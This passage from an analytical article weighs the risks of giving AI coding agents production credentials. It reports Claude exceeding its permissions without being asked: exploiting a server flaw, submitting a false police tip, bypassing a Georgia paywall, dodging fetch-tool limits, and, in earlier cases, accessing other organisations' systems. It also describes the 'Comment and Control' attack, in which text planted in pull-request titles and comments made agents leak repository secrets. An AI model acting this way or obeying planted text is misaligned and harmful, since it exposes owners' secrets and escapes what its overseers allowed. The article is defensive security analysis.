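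- Companies already take this risk with people. An inexperienced colleague might install malware or fall for a phishing message, but still gets the access the job requires.
- The newest models are harder to mislead with planted instructions. Gold uses only Claude and Codex, and wouldn't have given older models this much access.
- Hiding a credential doesn't remove the biggest danger. A coding agent that never sees the SSH key but gets a root shell, which has unlimited control of a server, can still delete everything on it.

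Gold would prefer to give each coding agent only the access its task needs, but thinks today's controls get in the way too often. Gold also thinks anyone who expects developers to always need tight controls is betting that the models won't improve further.

Gold's one firm condition is that the coding agents work on the developer's own trusted code. Gold says opening a random GitHub project with this much access would be "a **very bad idea**". Gold also runs the coding agents in Docker containers, mainly to keep them from interfering with each other and to contain mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder. Gold doesn't expect a container to stop a hijacked coding agent that holds production keys.

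### How far Gold's reasons go

The argument about speed is convincing for an outage at 3 a.m., when waiting for a fingerprint could keep a service down until morning. It is weaker for a package release, which can usually wait.

Gold is also right about the root shell. Presence checks have the same limit, because a touch approves only the login, not what the coding agent then deletes. To reduce what the agent can delete, the developer has to restrict what the account can do, for example to restarting one service.

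Still, hiding the key stops an attacker from copying it and using it later from another computer. Gold acknowledges that a credential proxy can narrow access, make it easier to revoke, and keep a record of what happened.

The comparison with a colleague supports giving coding agents access, but not necessarily the developer's own credentials. A new colleague normally gets a separate account, which the company can close. Gold's coding agents use Gold's SSH keys, so the servers' login records would show their work as Gold's. Copies of a model are also more likely than colleagues to make the same mistake. Planted text that misleads one copy will often mislead others, and an attacker can test it beforehand on their own copy.

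The condition about trusted code is harder to meet than it seems. TanStack's maintainers could trust everything in their main branch, but their release job still ran an attacker's code from a cache. A coding agent that investigates an outage also reads production logs, which often contain text that strangers sent to the server, so the log file may be untrustworthy even if Gold's repository is safe.

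### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, Liu and Zhong, April 2026) examined coding agents that run in GitHub Actions, where they review changes or respond to bug reports. These agents read strangers' text in an environment that contains secrets. The attack used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. The planted text led the agents to reveal the repository's API keys and access tokens.

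The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The attacker sent instructions through ordinary GitHub features, such as the title of a pull request or a comment on an issue, and got the secrets back the same way. With Anthropic's product, SecurityWeek reports, the secrets could appear as a security finding or in the job's log. The attacker didn't need their own server, so a rule that allowed the job to contact only GitHub wouldn't have stopped the theft.

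These were demonstrations by researchers, and they don't show how many projects were exposed. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets from pull requests that come from copies of a repository, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. This protects many public projects from strangers, but not those that have deliberately made secrets available to such pull requests, perhaps because their coding agent needs an API key to run.

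All three companies paid the researchers bug bounties. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), none had published a security advisory by mid-April, and Guan knew that some users were pinned to a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, those users would have had little reason to update.

A presence check on each use of a credential would have made the theft much less useful. If the secret had been a private key inside a security key, the coding agent couldn't have printed it in a comment. But nobody is at a CI runner to respond to the check, so it would also have stopped the legitimate job. Many of the services involved also accept only a token or an API key, so a security key would have nothing to sign.

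Having a person approve the job before it starts instead might have prevented some of the attacks, if that person had noticed the planted text and understood its purpose. Keeping valuable secrets out of any job that reads text from strangers is more dependable. One job can read the bug report and propose a change without having a token that can write to the repository, and a second job can publish the change after review.

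The findings don't refute Gold, who excludes unfamiliar code and was writing about the models available in September. They do show why that exclusion matters, since anyone can write a comment on a public repository, even if its code is trustworthy.

### What an injection test would have to show

Gold's argument depends on how often current models follow planted instructions, but Gold gives no rate. The post mentions improvements that Anthropic has reported from training its models and from extra checks in Claude Code. Even if these improvements are real, they may still leave too much risk for a coding agent with production access.

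A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. A model may resist a fixed list of known attacks but fail against an attacker who rewrites the text after each refusal. The result also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the whole product with its additional checks. Comment and Control tested attacks on finished products, and SecurityWeek reports that the attack on Gemini CLI Action got past its guardrails and obtained a full API key.

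The number of attempts matters too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one planted instruction in 1,000 succeeds and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success after *n* attempts is:

`1 - 0.999^n`

If each attack attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A determined attacker could expose a coding agent to that many if it reads logs and web pages all day. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who fails with one wording will try another, and a developer who notices the first attempt can block the rest.

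A person approving each request wouldn't necessarily do better, since the players in Wauters's game missed far more than one threat in 1,000. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a person sees only the requests that reach the approval prompt, while the model has to resist every malicious instruction it reads. Using both gives a developer some protection from each, unless the model's good record leads the developer to stop reading the approval prompts.

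### Unrequested actions without an attacker

Resistance to planted instructions also doesn't help if the model takes a harmful action on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
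- submitting a sensitive form when it shouldn't have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified each agency.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a message through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields empty. The Associated Press's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the message before it reached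 detectives.

Later in October, Anthropic confirmed a case from Georgia that fits the third kind. Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), which draws on reports by Axios and the Guardian, explains that an old version of a state website issued access tokens to visitors. Without being asked to, Claude requested a token and used it to get vote counts that the state normally charges for. Claude didn't access individual voters' records.

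A presence check on a developer's keys would not have prevented any of this. The police form needed no login, and the Georgia website gave a token to anyone who requested one. A visitor who can run commands through a software flaw doesn't need to log in, and using a URL shortener doesn't require the developer's credentials.

Controls on the action itself, such as requiring approval before Claude submitted any form or allowing it to contact only certain websites, could have helped. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in the report (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Turning off the internet works for a test, but Gold's coding agents couldn't repair a production server without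 a network connection.

The report doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Rijo points out that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred.

Anthropic's earlier investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no further cases as severe as those four.

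That suggests such incidents are rare, but it isn't a failure rate for coding agents with production keys. Many of the transcripts came from runs without internet access, where this kind of harm wasn't possible. The four incidents also happened under unusual conditions, during security tests in which Claude ran without its normal safeguards. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

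The October cases are more relevant to Gold's setup because some of them happened during ordinary work. Suppose a coding agent has to restart a failed service but lacks permission on that server. If the vault also contains a key for an administrator's account, the agent might use it to get around the restriction, even without a planted instruction. Requiring a touch to use the administrator's key would block the login while Gold was asleep. If Gold was at the desk, the requirement would help only if Gold noticed that the login was for the wrong account.
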